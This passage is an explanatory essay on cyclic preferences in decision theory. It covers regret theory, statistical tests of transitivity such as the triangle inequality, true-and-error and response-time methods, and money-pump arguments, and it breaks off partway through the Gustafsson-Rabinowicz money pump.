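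It's plausible that people often compare options in roughly this way. Tversky argues that it is easier to judge how much two job candidates differ in intelligence than to judge the combined effect of one candidate's intelligence and emotional stability. Someone choosing between two houses can decide that their differences in style and location cancel out, and then consider only whether the larger one is worth the extra money. How information is presented probably matters too. Tversky expects voters to evaluate candidates separately when each presents all of their views in turn, but to compare them issue by issue when a campaign covers one issue at a time. Similarly, a canteen might encourage comparison by listing the calories of all three dishes on one board.

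Bar-Hillel and Margalit add that people's judgements of differences are typically not linear. If so, cycles should be possible whenever people compare options on three or more dimensions. But slightly nonlinear judgements may produce cycles only among options very close in overall value, so we can infer little from this argument about how often people have cyclic preferences.

### Regret

Regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, applies a similar idea to choices with uncertain outcomes. Someone who chooses one gamble may later learn that the other would have paid more and regret the choice, or learn that it would have paid less and be glad. In the theory, people anticipate these feelings when they choose. The possible states of the world take the place of dimensions:

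x ≽ y if and only if p₁Q(u(x₁) − u(y₁)) + p₂Q(u(x₂) − u(y₂)) + … ≥ 0

In this formula, p₁ is the probability of the first state, x₁ is what x pays in that state, and Q converts a difference in utility into its effect on the choice. If Q is linear, the sum is the difference between the gambles' average utilities, so preferences are transitive. Regret theory usually assumes that doubling a difference more than doubles its effect, because missing out on a lot is especially painful.

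Suppose the canteen holds a raffle by drawing a red, green or blue ball, each with a probability of one third. Ana can have one of three tickets:

| Ticket | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £30 | £10 | £0 |
| B | £0 | £30 | £10 |
| C | £10 | £0 | £30 |

Suppose her utility is the prize in tens of pounds, and Q squares each difference and keeps its sign. Compared with B, ticket A is three units better on red, two worse on green and one worse on blue. The sum is (9 − 4 − 1)/3, or about 1.33, so she prefers A. The same calculation makes her prefer B to C and C to A. In each case, the prospect of missing out on £30 outweighs two smaller disappointments.

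Every ticket offers the same chance of winning each prize, so anyone who valued the tickets separately would be indifferent between them. The cycle arises only because one draw decides what all the tickets pay. If each ticket had its own draw, then for any two tickets, each would be as likely to beat the other by any given amount. Ana's anticipated regrets would cancel, and she too would be indifferent.

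According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, salience theory can also produce cycles, because it gives extra weight to payment differences that stand out. How much a gamble's payment stands out depends on what the other gamble pays in the same state. The evidence on whether people behave as regret theory predicts is mixed. *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods* (Starmer, Loomes and Sugden, 1991) reports systematic violations of transitivity, but Birnbaum and colleagues say that later tests have not found the cycles regret theory predicts.

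### Choosing the likelier winner

If Ana only wants the ticket that is more likely to pay more, regardless of how much more, her preferences reverse. B pays more than A on green and blue, C pays more than B on red and blue, and A pays more than C on red and green. She therefore prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, the same kind of cycle that majority rule can produce, with each colour counting as one vote.

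Cycles can appear even when the gambles don't depend on the same draw. Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybula described this possibility in 1959. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, illustrate it with a fund manager who wants the investment portfolio that is most likely to do better than its rival. There are three portfolios with independent returns:

- A yields $4 million with a probability of 2/3 and $1 million with a probability of 1/3.
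- B always yields $3 million.
- C yields $5 million with a probability of 1/3 and $2 million with a probability of 2/3.

A beats B when A yields $4 million, which has a probability of 2/3. B beats C when C yields $2 million, which also has a probability of 2/3. C beats A when C yields $5 million, or when C yields $2 million and A yields $1 million, which has a total probability of 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. The manager therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A manager who valued each portfolio by its average return would be indifferent, because all three averages are $3 million.

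Steinhaus and Trybula showed that if three independent options form such a cycle, the winning probabilities cannot all exceed (√5 − 1)/2, or about 61.8 per cent. The raffle tickets can exceed this limit, each beating the next two thirds of the time, because they depend on the same draw.

The manager's preferences are not a mistake if the aim is to beat a single rival. Butler and Pogrebna point out that businesses sometimes reward people for coming out ahead, whatever the margin. Ana is less likely to ignore how much better one dish is than another. But she might still make similar choices by taking a shortcut. Instead of working out the odds, she might imagine one way each option could turn out and choose the option with the better imagined outcome.

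If someone using this shortcut imagines fresh outcomes for each pair of portfolios, the probability of the manager's cycle is 2/3 × 2/3 × 5/9 = 20/81. The probability of the opposite cycle is 1/3 × 1/3 × 4/9 = 4/81. The total probability of a cycle is 24/81 = 8/27, or about 30 per cent. *On the Likelihood of Cyclic Comparisons* (Rubinstein and Segal, 2011) proves that the shortcut can't produce cycles more often than this.

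### Values that change between comparisons

A person's choices can form a cycle even if she has an ordering every time she chooses. Suppose Ana is equally likely to be in one of three moods, and her ordering comes from appetite in one, health in another and imitation in the third. With the rankings from the day of the lentil soup, she chooses cake over soup in two of the three moods, soup over salad in two and salad over cake in two. This is the Condorcet paradox with moods in place of voters.

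Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use the same pattern to question a common test, weak stochastic transitivity. It requires that someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time. Ana violates it because she chooses cake over salad only a third of the time, even though her preferences are not cyclic at any moment.

Learning can have a similar effect. In *A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory* (Perepelitsa 2019), each option has a fixed starting strength, and the reward from the person's last choice is added to the strength of the option they chose. The person is more likely to choose a stronger option next. Perepelitsa counts someone as preferring X to Y if, over many choices between the two, they choose X more than half the time. He proves that these preferences need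 not be transitive when the person remembers only the last result. An option's strength depends on whether the person has just chosen it, which depends on what the alternative was. With a long memory, the results average out and each option's strength becomes nearly constant, so the preferences form an ordering.

Storing a value for each option therefore guarantees transitivity only if the values stay the same from one comparison to the next, or change too little to alter their order.

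### Whether a common scale in the brain would prevent cycles

Some neuroscientists propose that the brain values very different things on a common scale, which lets people compare a meal with money or their friends' approval. If Ana's hunger, her concern for her health and her friends' example all contributed to one value for each dish, she might seem unable to have cyclic preferences.

There is some evidence that different sources of preference affect the same brain regions. In Hare, Camerer and Rangel's study, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex of self-controlled dieters reflected both the taste and the healthiness of food. In the experiment by Campbell-Meiklejohn and colleagues, the ventral striatum responded to both preferred songs and reviewers' agreement. But a brain scan averages over many cells, so two kinds of value can activate the same region without being on the same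 scale.

The brain seems to make more than one valuation of an option, as suggested by the separation of "wanting" from "liking" and the signs of conflict in Hutcherson's experiment. It might still combine these separate signals on a common scale just before a choice, but the evidence is better for some convergence than for a complete common scale.

Even a complete common scale would not rule out cycles, because a dish's value on it could depend on what the dish is compared with. Suppose the cake is worth 8 to Ana when she compares it with soup, but only 5 when she compares it with salad, because the salad reminds her how unhealthy the cake is. Soup is always worth 7 and salad always worth 6. Ana then prefers cake to soup by 8 to 7, soup to salad by 7 to 6, and salad to cake by 6 to 5, even though she always uses the same scale and prefers the dish with the higher value. Cycles might also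 arise if the brain uses the scale only to measure differences between dishes, as in the additive difference model, and never gives each dish its own value.

The scans of dieters can't show whether a food's value depends on the alternative. Each person compared every food with a single reference food, so the brain's response could have represented the food's own value or its advantage over that reference. To distinguish these two possibilities, researchers would have to scan people while they compared cake with soup, soup with salad and salad with cake, and check whether the response to each dish stayed the same when the alternative changed.

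Some behavioural evidence suggests that an option's value depends on the alternative it is compared with. Butler and Pogrebna cite eye-tracking experiments as clear evidence against fixed values, at least when options are close enough in value that people need to compare their features. But eye movements alone can't settle this, because someone who looks back and forth between the prices of two houses, and then between their sizes, may be adding up the differences linearly, which gives the same preferences as fixed values.

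Lee and Holyoak's experiments provide more direct evidence, because people's ratings of snacks moved apart as they compared them. That change alone wouldn't produce a cycle, since it mostly widened the gap in favour of the snack people went on to choose. A cycle could occur only if changing the alternative altered the values enough to reverse at least one preference. A common scale would help Ana compare unlike things, but it would guarantee an ordering only if each dish kept its place on the scale in every comparison.

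## Whether observed cycles show intransitive preferences

Suppose a researcher offers Ana each pair of dishes once, and she takes cake over soup, soup over salad and salad over cake. Her preferences may be cyclic, or she may have an ordering and have made one careless choice, or her ordering may have changed between the first choice and the last. In May's experiment, each student made every comparison only once, so we can't tell how many of the 17 who gave the predicted cycle would have given it again. Later researchers often asked people the same question more than once and found that their answers frequently differed. Most of the dispute about transitivity is over how to interpret this variation.

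### Tversky's gambles

For his 1969 experiment, Tversky gave 18 volunteers a preliminary test and kept the eight who seemed most prone to cycles. They chose between pairs of gambles drawn from a set of five. In 2007 dollars, the first gamble paid $28.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each subsequent gamble paid $1.40 less but had a 1/24 higher probability of paying, so the fifth paid $22.40 with a probability of 11/24. Each person saw all ten possible pairs 20 times, with other choices in between to make earlier answers harder to remember. They had to pick one gamble each time, even if they were indifferent.

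Tversky counted a person as preferring whichever gamble they chose more than half the time. If these majority choices violated weak stochastic transitivity, he took this as evidence of intransitive preferences. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, who review the history of the dispute, almost everyone he tested violated weak stochastic transitivity at least once.

But a violation alone doesn't show that a person's preferences are intransitive. Someone who is indifferent between all five gambles and chooses by tossing a coin would violate weak stochastic transitivity about 88 per cent of the time. Leaving ties aside, her majority choices in the ten pairs can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns, and only 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 of these are orderings. So we need to know whether a person's choices violate the condition by more than chance would explain.

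In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne showed that Tversky had calculated statistical significance incorrectly. The standard formula he used fails when someone is close to indifferent, because their choices are then at the edge of what his transitivity condition allows. With the correct formula, only one of his violations remained significant. The correction had little effect on the literature. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, found more than 600 citations of Tversky over 20 years but fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne. They also counted 110 studies since 1985 that still presented Tversky's experiment as showing violations of transitivity or of rational choice.

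### An adviser who picks the nearest meeting place

Regenwetter and colleagues also argue that weak stochastic transitivity is the wrong condition to test, however good the statistics are. In their example, a student repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places: the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). In 30 offers of each pair, she chooses A over B 20 times, B over C 20 times and C over A 20 times, so the student starts to doubt that she is rational.

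She always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught. On Mondays she teaches beside the alumni centre and ranks the places A, B, C. On Wednesdays she teaches beside the library and ranks them B, C, A. On Fridays she teaches across the street from the coffee shop and ranks them C, A, B. Her preferences change, but they are never cyclic, because she has an ordering every time she chooses. The same is true of Ana when her mood changes which consideration she goes by.

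What can't happen, if a person always chooses from some ordering? Take any ordering of x, y and z. Give it one point if it ranks x above y and another if it ranks y above z, and subtract a point if it ranks x above z. An ordering can't score 2, because it would have to rank x above y and y above z without ranking x above z. So it scores 1 at most. Now let P(x, y) be the probability that the person chooses x over y. If she draws an ordering at random for each choice, the average score of the orderings she draws is P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z). An average can't be higher than the highest score, which gives the triangle inequality:

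P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1

Regenwetter and colleagues compare the student's adviser with a second adviser, whose choices look more sensible:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak stochastic transitivity | Left side of the triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Violated | 1 |
| Second adviser | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Satisfied | 1.1 |

No mixture of orderings could produce the second adviser's choices. If a mixture led him to choose A over B nine times out of ten, and B over C nine times out of ten, it would also lead him to choose A over C at least eight times out of ten.

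Five options give ten sets of three, and each set can form a cycle in two directions, so there are 20 triangle inequalities to check. If a person's probabilities satisfy all 20, some mixture of strict orderings would produce them. (Six or more options require further conditions.) Together, the inequalities allow a smaller range of probabilities than weak stochastic transitivity does, so this is the stricter test overall, even though the first adviser passes it.

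### Few significant violations

Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to 107 data sets from earlier experiments on groups. Here P(x, y) is the proportion of people who chose x over y, and the test checks whether the proportions could arise if everyone had an ordering, though not necessarily the same one. The proportions violated the inequalities in 12 of the 107 sets, and in four the violation was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. We would expect up to about five significant violations by chance if no group really violated the inequalities.

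This is weaker evidence for transitivity than it looks, because a group can pass the test even if many of its members have cyclic preferences. Suppose half of a group prefers cake to soup, soup to salad and salad to cake, while the other half ranks salad first, soup second and cake third. Then half the group chooses cake over soup, half chooses soup over salad, and nobody chooses cake over salad. The left side of the inequality is ½ + ½ − 0 = 1, which the inequality allows. Regenwetter and colleagues also don't rely much on the group data, but their reason is that the test requires choices to be independent of each other. They may not have been in some of the experiments, because people could change earlier answers.

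They then analyzed individuals' choices. Six of Tversky's eight participants violated the inequalities, but the violation was statistically significant for only one. If none of the ten people he had screened out would have violated them, that is one significant violation among 18 people, which chance could easily explain.

Finally, they repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened undergraduates. Each student chose 20 times from every pair in three sets of five gambles. The first set was Tversky's, with the prizes adjusted for inflation. In the second, every gamble was worth $8.80 on average, which made the choices harder. The prizes in the third were gift certificates for goods such as coffee, sandwiches or film rentals. One student significantly violated the inequalities in both cash sets, and no other student did so in any set.

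To check that their test could detect violations, Regenwetter and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, drawing their choice probabilities at random from the whole range that violates the inequalities. The test rejected about 77 per cent of them. Because the simulation included only people who violated the inequalities, it doesn't measure how often the test would detect a person with cyclic preferences whose choice probabilities satisfy them.

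### Why counting cycles can mislead

Regenwetter and colleagues show that the number of cycles a person produces is hard to interpret, because reversing a single preference in an ordering can create one cycle or many. Suppose someone compares the numbers from 0 to 101 and always prefers the larger, except that she prefers 0 to 2. Her preferences contain one cycle of three: 2 over 1, 1 over 0, and 0 over 2. If her only exception is instead that she prefers 0 to 101, they contain 100 such cycles, one for each number in between.

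We can still learn something by comparing the counts of cycles in their own experiment with coin tossing. They grouped each student's first choices from the ten pairs into one round, the second choices into another, and so on, which gives 20 rounds with ten sets of three gambles in each. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would produce cycles in about 50 of these 200 sets. In the two cash conditions, seven students had between 42 and 55 cycles, but only one of them significantly violated the triangle inequalities. Coin tossing easily satisfies the inequalities, since ½ + ½ − ½ is only ½. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a student drew on any ordering when she chose.

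In the gift certificate condition, by contrast, nobody had more than 24 cycles, and 11 of the 18 students had five or fewer. The students had ranked the certificates before the experiment. Someone who much prefers coffee to sandwiches can choose the coffee each time without comparing the odds closely, but can't do this when choosing between similar cash gambles.

### Separating errors from changes of mind

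The psychologist Michael Birnbaum thinks that neither of these conditions can settle whether someone's preferences are transitive. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum 2021) describes a person who always ranks X first, Y second and Z third, but who mistakenly chooses the lower-ranked option 10 per cent of the time between X and Y, 10 per cent between Y and Z, and 30 per cent between X and Z. Her probabilities of choosing the higher-ranked option are then 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, the same as the second adviser's. She violates the triangle inequality although her preferences are transitive and never change.

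People can also mistake cyclic preferences for transitive ones. Suppose a person has one cycle a third of the time, the reverse cycle a third of the time, and the ordering X, Y, Z the remaining third. She then chooses X over Y two thirds of the time, and likewise Y over Z and X over Z. These frequencies satisfy both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality, even though her preferences are cyclic two thirds of the time.

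Birnbaum's solution is to offer each choice at least twice in the same short session. His true-and-error model assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed during a session, so if she answers the same question differently, she must have made an error at least once. Suppose she truly prefers X to Y in a proportion *p* of sessions and chooses against her preference with probability *e*. Then

P(she chooses X) = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

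P(she gives two different answers) = 2e(1 − e)

Choice frequencies alone could not separate *p* from *e*, but the second formula gives *e* because it doesn't contain *p*. Whichever option she prefers, her answers differ only if she errs exactly once. If they differ in 18 per cent of sessions, *e* is 0.1. If she also chooses X 66 per cent of the time, the first formula becomes 0.66 = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), so *p* is 0.7.

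Repeated answers also help to identify cycles. Suppose Ana ranks cake first, soup second and salad third, and errs 10 per cent of the time in every pair. She produces the cycle she started with if her only error is choosing salad over cake, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1 per cent of rounds. She produces it in both rounds of a session only 0.081² = 0.7 per cent of the time. If she really had that cycle of preferences, she would show it in both rounds 0.9⁶ = 53 per cent of the time. Someone who repeats the same cycle across many sessions is therefore unlikely to be producing it by random error alone.

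With three pairs, there are eight patterns of true preference and, over two rounds, 64 patterns of answers. Birnbaum estimates how often a person has each true pattern, then tests whether the model fits significantly worse when he sets the frequencies of the two cyclic patterns to zero.

Regenwetter and colleagues assume nearly the reverse, that a person may draw a new ordering for every choice but never makes an error in following it. They say that allowing for errors would only reduce the small number of violations they found. They also assume that a person's answers are statistically independent. Birnbaum argues that this was false in their own experiment, and that people's preferences drift, so answers given closer together in time are more alike. A later paper coauthored by Regenwetter disputed his analysis, and Birnbaum rejects its objections. His own assumption could also fail if someone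 changes her mind during a session, but most people's preferences plausibly change less in a few minutes than over several weeks.

### Tests of regret theory

Errors also complicate the evidence for regret theory, which predicts cycles in one direction only. In experiments that Starmer, Loomes and Sugden reported in 1991, cycles in the predicted direction were more common than the reverse. This asymmetry would rule out errors as the explanation only if errors were equally likely to produce cycles in either direction.

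Random errors can produce one cycle more often than the other even when preferences are transitive. Ana, with her ordering of cake, soup and salad, needs one error to produce the first cycle but two to produce the reverse. At an error rate of 10 per cent, she produces the first in 8.1 per cent of rounds and the reverse in 0.9 per cent (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9). A group of people with her ordering would therefore show the first cycle nine times as often as the reverse. Sopher and Gigliotti repeated the experiments in 1993 and found that a model with transitive preferences and random errors could account for the results. However, the error rates had to be over 25 per cent, which is high for choices between two simple gambles. Starmer and Sugden found the same imbalance again in 1998, but in a form that was hard to explain even with regret theory.

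An experiment with gambles designed for each participant also produced only a few cycles. Earlier experiments may have used the wrong gambles for most participants, because people differ in how much they anticipate regretting a missed prize, and gambles that produce a cycle in one person might not do so in another. In *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015) therefore measured each participant's sensitivity to regret and to similarity between options, then designed gambles for that person. Their result is stronger evidence against these theories than a failure to find cycles with standard gambles, because each person faced the choices in which the theories predicted a cycle for them.

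Baillon and colleagues suggest that such theories focus too narrowly on how two gambles compare and leave out how the prizes within one gamble affect each other. If so, people may still have cyclic preferences, but for reasons that regret theory doesn't describe.

### Cycles that survived a sceptic's analysis

Butler and Pogrebna's 2018 experiment used gambles designed to produce cycles in anyone who chooses whichever gamble is more likely to pay more. Each gamble had three equally likely prizes. In one set, X paid £15, £15 or £3, Y always paid £10, and Z paid £27, £5 or £5. X will probably pay more than Y, Y more than Z, and Z more than X, with the same probabilities as for the fund manager's portfolios. The experiment included 11 such sets, and 100 people made every choice twice.

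Some people's choices formed the predicted cycle, but more formed its reverse. When Birnbaum reanalysed the data with a true-and-error model in 2020, he estimated that about 11 per cent of preference patterns were the predicted cycle and 18 per cent the reverse. The evidence for cycles was statistically significant in four of the 11 sets. So Birnbaum, who had shown how easily errors can produce apparent cycles, agreed with Butler that these were real violations of transitivity. But choosing the gamble more likely to give the higher payoff can't fully explain them, because it doesn't predict the more common cycle. At least when a single draw decides both gambles, the additive difference model can produce either cycle, depending on whether it gives large differences more or less than proportional weight.

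These percentages don't show whether a few people had cyclic preferences all the time or many people had them occasionally. To find out, Birnbaum asked 22 people to make the same choices twice in each of 30 sessions. Seven of them showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time. Most of the others made choices consistent with transitivity.

Fourteen of the 22 participants showed evidence that their true preferences had changed during the experiment. For 21 of the 22, answers tended to differ more between sessions that were further apart, though not significantly for seven of them. Changing preferences therefore seem to be at least as common as cyclic ones, and some people have both. A researcher who treats all variation as error, or all of it as changing preferences, will misdescribe many participants.

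### Using response times

The studies so far have used only people's choices. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, a working paper by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues first released in 2022 and revised in 2024, also uses how long people took to choose. It relies on the well-established findings that people answer more consistently and faster when a choice is easier.

Suppose that on each occasion Ana feels a preference for cake or soup of some strength, which varies around a fixed average. She chooses whichever dish she then favours, and the more strongly she favours it, the faster she chooses. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues want to know the sign of the average. They prove that it favours x over y if, for every time limit *t*,

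P(x, y) × F(x, y)(t) ≥ P(y, x) × F(y, x)(t)

and the left side is greater for at least one *t*. (If the two sides are always equal, the average does not favour y, but Ana may be indifferent.) F(x, y)(t) is the share of her choices of x over y that she makes within time *t*. The condition therefore means that, whatever the time limit, she has chosen x within it at least as often as y.

This requires more than choosing x most of the time. Suppose Ana is equally likely to be in any of three moods. In two of them she prefers cake to soup by 1, and in the third she prefers soup to cake by 2. She chooses cake two thirds of the time, but the average strength of her preference for cake is (1 + 1 − 2)/3 = 0. Since she feels more strongly when she chooses soup, she chooses it faster. Her fastest choices will therefore include more soup than cake, so the condition fails and the method reveals no preference.

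The method can therefore handle the adviser who picks the nearest meeting place. If a person gives each option a value on every occasion, the average strength of her preference for x over y is the average value of x minus the average value of y. These average strengths can't form a cycle, however much her values change from one occasion to the next. So if the condition reveals a cycle, and the assumption about speed is right, she can't have been choosing from a changing mixture of orderings.

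The method can give the wrong result if that assumption is false. Suppose Ana takes two seconds over every choice, whatever her mood. She will choose cake twice as often as soup, so the method will reveal a preference for cake. If her moods affect the other two pairs in the same way, it will reveal a complete cycle, although she had an ordering in every mood. There is strong evidence that people usually choose faster when a choice is easier, but the method also requires that speed within each pair depend only on strength of preference. This might not hold for a person who is both hungrier and more impatient on some days.

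### How many cycles the response times confirm

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied their method to two existing datasets. In the first, which Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro published in 2015, 60 people chose between lotteries from two sets of five, making each choice 12 times in each of four conditions. In the second, which Kalenscher and colleagues published in 2010, 30 people made choices while in a brain scanner. They used the same five lotteries that led Ana to choose in cycles when she ignored small differences in the odds, and chose 20 times between the lotteries in each pair.

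In the table below, a loop is any series of lotteries that returns to its start, such as 1, 2, 3 and back to 1. The method is meant to establish whether a person's preferences around a loop form a cycle. The figures are averages across people.

| | Davis-Stober data | Kalenscher data |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in which the method reveals a preference | 57% | 77% |
| Loops that violate weak stochastic transitivity | 21% | 15% |
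| Loops in which the method reveals every preference | 21% | 54% |
| Cycles, as a share of these fully revealed loops | 19% | 14% |
| Violations of weak stochastic transitivity that the method confirms as cycles | 19% | 40% |

The method thus leaves most apparent violations unconfirmed, so they could be due to noise or to real cycles. Multiplying the averages suggests that confirmed cycles make up roughly 4 per cent of all loops in the first dataset and 6 to 8 per cent in the second. The share of fully revealed loops that were cycles also varied between people, from none to half in the Kalenscher data.

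Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that some people have intransitive preferences. That claim seems too strong, because their proof concerns a person's true probabilities and response times, whereas the data contain only 12 or 20 choices per pair in each condition. They apply the proof's condition directly to the observed figures without allowing for sampling error. In their example of a confirmed cycle, one participant chose the $400 lottery over the $425 one 65 per cent of the time, the $425 lottery over the $450 one 90 per cent of the time, and the $450 lottery over the $400 one 60 per cent of the time. Twenty tosses of a fair coin would give at least 60 per cent heads about a quarter of the time. The response times add some information to the 60 per cent figure, but they come from the same 20 choices.

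A similar doubt applies to the comparison between the table's second and fourth rows. Cycles are about as common among fully revealed loops as violations of weak stochastic transitivity are among all loops. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that real cycles may be just as common where the method can't confirm them. But the shares would also be similar if the method selected loops without removing much of the noise. The researchers could distinguish these explanations by simulating people with transitive preferences who make the same number of choices as the real participants, and counting the cycles the method wrongly confirms.

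Tiredness is unlikely to explain the cycles, because participants showed no more confirmed cycles in the second half of a session than in the first. Time limits made no significant difference either. In the Davis-Stober data, people averaged about two seconds per choice without a limit, well under the four seconds they had when there was one.

### Why few cycles do not prove an ordering

Rubinstein and Segal show that people can produce few cycles without having any fixed ordering. Given three gambles, someone who compares one imagined outcome of each produces a cycle no more than about 30 per cent of the time, and someone who draws an ordering at random for each comparison does so at most a third of the time. An experimenter who finds cycles in only 20 per cent of sets of three options therefore can't conclude from that rate alone that people have orderings and occasionally make mistakes.

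If the person remembers part of the previous comparison, the limit falls further. Suppose Ana compares two gambles by imagining an outcome for each, then reuses the second gamble's imagined outcome when she compares it with a third. She then produces a cycle at most 1/4 of the time. If each gamble has only two possible outcomes, someone who chooses the order of her comparisons can always keep this to 1/16 or less.

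Experiments with more options are more informative because random choices are less likely to form an ordering by chance. A coin tosser's choices form an ordering 75 per cent of the time with three options, 37.5 per cent with four and about 12 per cent with five. The students who produced hardly any cycles among the five gift certificate gambles were therefore not choosing at random between options that seemed equal. Rubinstein and Segal note that a person who compares imagined outcomes will almost certainly produce a cycle somewhere if there are enough gambles with similar prospects. The students might still have compared imagined outcomes if one gamble in each pair nearly always came out better, but then their choices would be as predictable as if they had an ordering.

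### How common cycles are

Estimates of how many people have cyclic preferences depend heavily on the method. One of the 18 students in Regenwetter and colleagues' experiment significantly violated the triangle inequalities, while 7 of Birnbaum's 22 participants showed evidence of cycles. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter concluded in 2015 that models allowing cycles best described 7 of the 30 people in Kalenscher's experiment. Using the same data, Ranyard and colleagues found in 2020 that a version of the additive difference model fitted 14 of them well. That model allows cycles but can also produce transitive orderings, so a good fit doesn't prove that all 14 had cyclic preferences.

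The evidence best supports the view that most people's choices are compatible with transitive preferences most of the time, and that a minority have cyclic preferences over some options. That minority may be as large as a quarter or a third in experiments designed to find cycles. It is probably smaller in everyday life, because experimenters pick options they expect to produce cycles and rarely include one that is clearly better than the rest.

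*Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) tested all the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice between gambles. Much earlier research had concentrated on one of them, independence, which says roughly that adding the same extra possibility to two gambles shouldn't change which one a person prefers. For most participants, departures from independence were small compared with departures from two more basic requirements, which are having an ordering and preferring a gamble that offers a better chance of larger prizes. This suggests that inconsistency is still worth taking seriously, but the comparison combines the two requirements, so we can't tell from it how much of the inconsistency came from intransitive preferences.

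Cycles seem most likely when the options involve a trade-off and are close in overall value. The Davis-Stober data cover two sets of lotteries. In both, the probability of winning changed by 1/24 from one lottery to the next, but the prizes differed by $1.27 in one set and by $3.13 to $4.96 in the other. All ten of the most frequent confirmed cycles came from the set with the smaller gaps. In one of them, people twice accepted $1.27 less for an extra 1/24 chance of winning, but then accepted a 2/24 lower chance of winning for $2.54 more. Several of the most frequent cycles in the Kalenscher data ran the other way, with people repeatedly giving up a little probability for a larger prize until the total loss of probability was too much for them.

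This fits the idea that people ignore or discount small differences, but errors are also most common when options are closely matched. If sampling error produced some of the confirmed cycles, we would expect many of those cycles to involve closely matched options too.

Less evidence exists about other kinds of option. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite experiments that found intransitive choices between sums of money at different dates and between products with several features, such as flights and sound systems. The evidence is weaker for choices between medical treatments or potential sexual partners. Some of it comes from other species. When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on gray jays gathering food to hoard, four of the 12 birds significantly violated the triangle inequalities.

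None of these experiments tests a person in Ana's position, whose hunger, plan and friends each favour a different dish. Choices between money gambles, which differ in prize and probability, don't set a bodily need against a plan or a wish to do as others do. To test for a cycle like Ana's, researchers could offer people all three pairs of dishes twice in each of many lunchtime sessions, always at the same level of hunger and with the same information about what their friends had taken. Repeated choices within a session would help identify errors, and differences between sessions would show whether preferences had changed. The researchers would also have to let people say they were indifferent, since a forced choice between two equally attractive lunches can look like a preference.

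## Whether preferences ought to be transitive

A minority of people probably have cyclic preferences over some options, but that doesn't settle whether they are making a mistake. The best-known argument that they are is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves her with the option she started with and less money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences traces the idea to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s.

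Suppose Ana prefers cake to soup, soup to salad and salad to cake, and will pay 10 cents to swap any dish for one she prefers. She is holding a salad when someone offers her three swaps in turn.

| Swap | Ana now has | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Salad | 0 cents |
| Salad for soup | Soup | 10 cents |
| Soup for cake | Cake | 20 cents |
| Cake for salad | Salad | 30 cents |

She ends up with salad again and is 30 cents poorer, and the offers can now start again. To conclude that her preferences are irrational, we need several premises:

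- Her preferences stay the same throughout.
- However much she has already paid, she will pay something more for a dish she prefers.
- She accepts every swap she prefers, without considering what will follow.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- If preferences would force someone to act irrationally in some possible situation, they are irrational even if that situation never arises.

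In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends the last premise by arguing that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck. So the fact that nobody is likely to make Ana these offers doesn't make her preferences rational. The third premise is the easiest to reject.

### An agent who looks ahead

The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that someone who foresees that the trades will lose them money can refuse them. Gustafsson agrees that the agent must know all the offers in advance, because losing money to someone better informed is not necessarily a sign of irrationality. If Ana knows the offers, she can use backward induction, which means predicting what she would do at the last offer and using that prediction to decide about the earlier ones.

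- At the third offer, she would have cake and have paid 20 cents. She would pay another 10 cents for salad.
- At the second offer, accepting would therefore lead to salad for 30 cents in total, while refusing would leave her with soup for 10 cents. She prefers the soup, so she would refuse.
- At the first offer, accepting leads to soup for 10 cents, while refusing leaves her with free salad. She accepts.

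Ana buys the soup and stops. She has paid once, for a dish she prefers to the one she had.

In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz writes that he too once thought foresight would stop the pump, but then discovered a version that works on people who use backward induction. The exploiter still makes only three offers, but repeats any offer that Ana refuses. She would always accept the last one. If she takes the soup and then the cake, she will end up with salad for 30 cents. If she takes the soup but refuses the cake, she will get the same offer again and end up with cake for 20 cents. She prefers the salad at that price, so once she has the soup she will take the cake. If she refuses the soup, she will take it when the exploiter offers it again, then take the cake, and end up with cake for 20 cents. Her first choice is therefore between salad for 30 cents and cake for 20 cents, so she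 accepts the first offer and loses 30 cents, even though she foresees the loss.

This argument assumes that Ana would trust herself to choose rationally even after an irrational choice. Suppose she instead predicts that if she took the soup, she would turn down the cake twice and be left with soup. She should then refuse the first offer, because refusing would lead to cake, which she prefers. The mistake she predicts would therefore follow only an irrational choice, and it is hard to see why a rational person must rule out such a mistake.

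Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem by putting the payment first. Ana has her salad and again knows about three offers, but now accepting any of them ends the series:

1. She can pay 10 cents to keep her salad and hear no more offers.
2. If she refuses, she can swap the salad for cake at no charge.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap the salad for soup at no charge.

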